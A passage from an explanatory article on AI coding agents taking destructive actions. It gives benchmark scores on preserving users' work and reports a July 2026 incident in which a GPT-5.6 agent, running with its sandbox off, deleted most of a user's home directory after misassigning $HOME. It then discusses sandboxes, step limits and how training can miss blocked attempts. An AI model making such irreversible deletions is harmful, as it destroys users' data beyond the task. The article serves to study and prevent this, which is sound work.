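| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions but preserved the user's work in only 8% of these cases. The two tests differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that learning not to overwrite edits during a task doesn't automatically teach an agent to clean up safely afterwards. Performance improved greatly after training on clean-up itself, although GPT-5.4 still reversed its changes perfectly in less than a fifth of cases.

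Training also didn't prevent a different kind of mistake. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that a GPT-5.6 agent had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, described the usual cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026): the model tries to point the variable $HOME, which normally points to the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, then deletes the real home directory by mistake.

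Rewarding an agent for respecting a user's edits teaches it which changes to leave alone, but gives it little practice at checking where a delete command will take effect. OpenAI found only a handful of such cases. It also reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

### Limits outside the agent

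Most of the July deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and switched off its sandbox, which by default stops the agent from editing files outside the project folder. This protection works however the model behaves, but the agent can still delete files inside the folder that somebody needs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI began steering users towards safer permission settings and adding further safeguards in response to the deletions.

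Step limits work in a similar way. They don't make an agent any better at stopping on its own, so it may keep acting if somebody raises the limit. A separate program that checks for success and halts the robot can prevent later damage, as long as the robot doesn't have to keep holding something in place.

Outside limits can also keep an agent in training from learning that an action is harmful. If a sandbox blocks every dangerous deletion and the reward doesn't count the attempt, the agent isn't penalised for trying to delete the wrong folder. It may then try the same command on a computer without a sandbox. Designers can avoid this by penalising blocked attempts, or by letting the deletion go ahead on a disposable copy of the files and scoring what is left.
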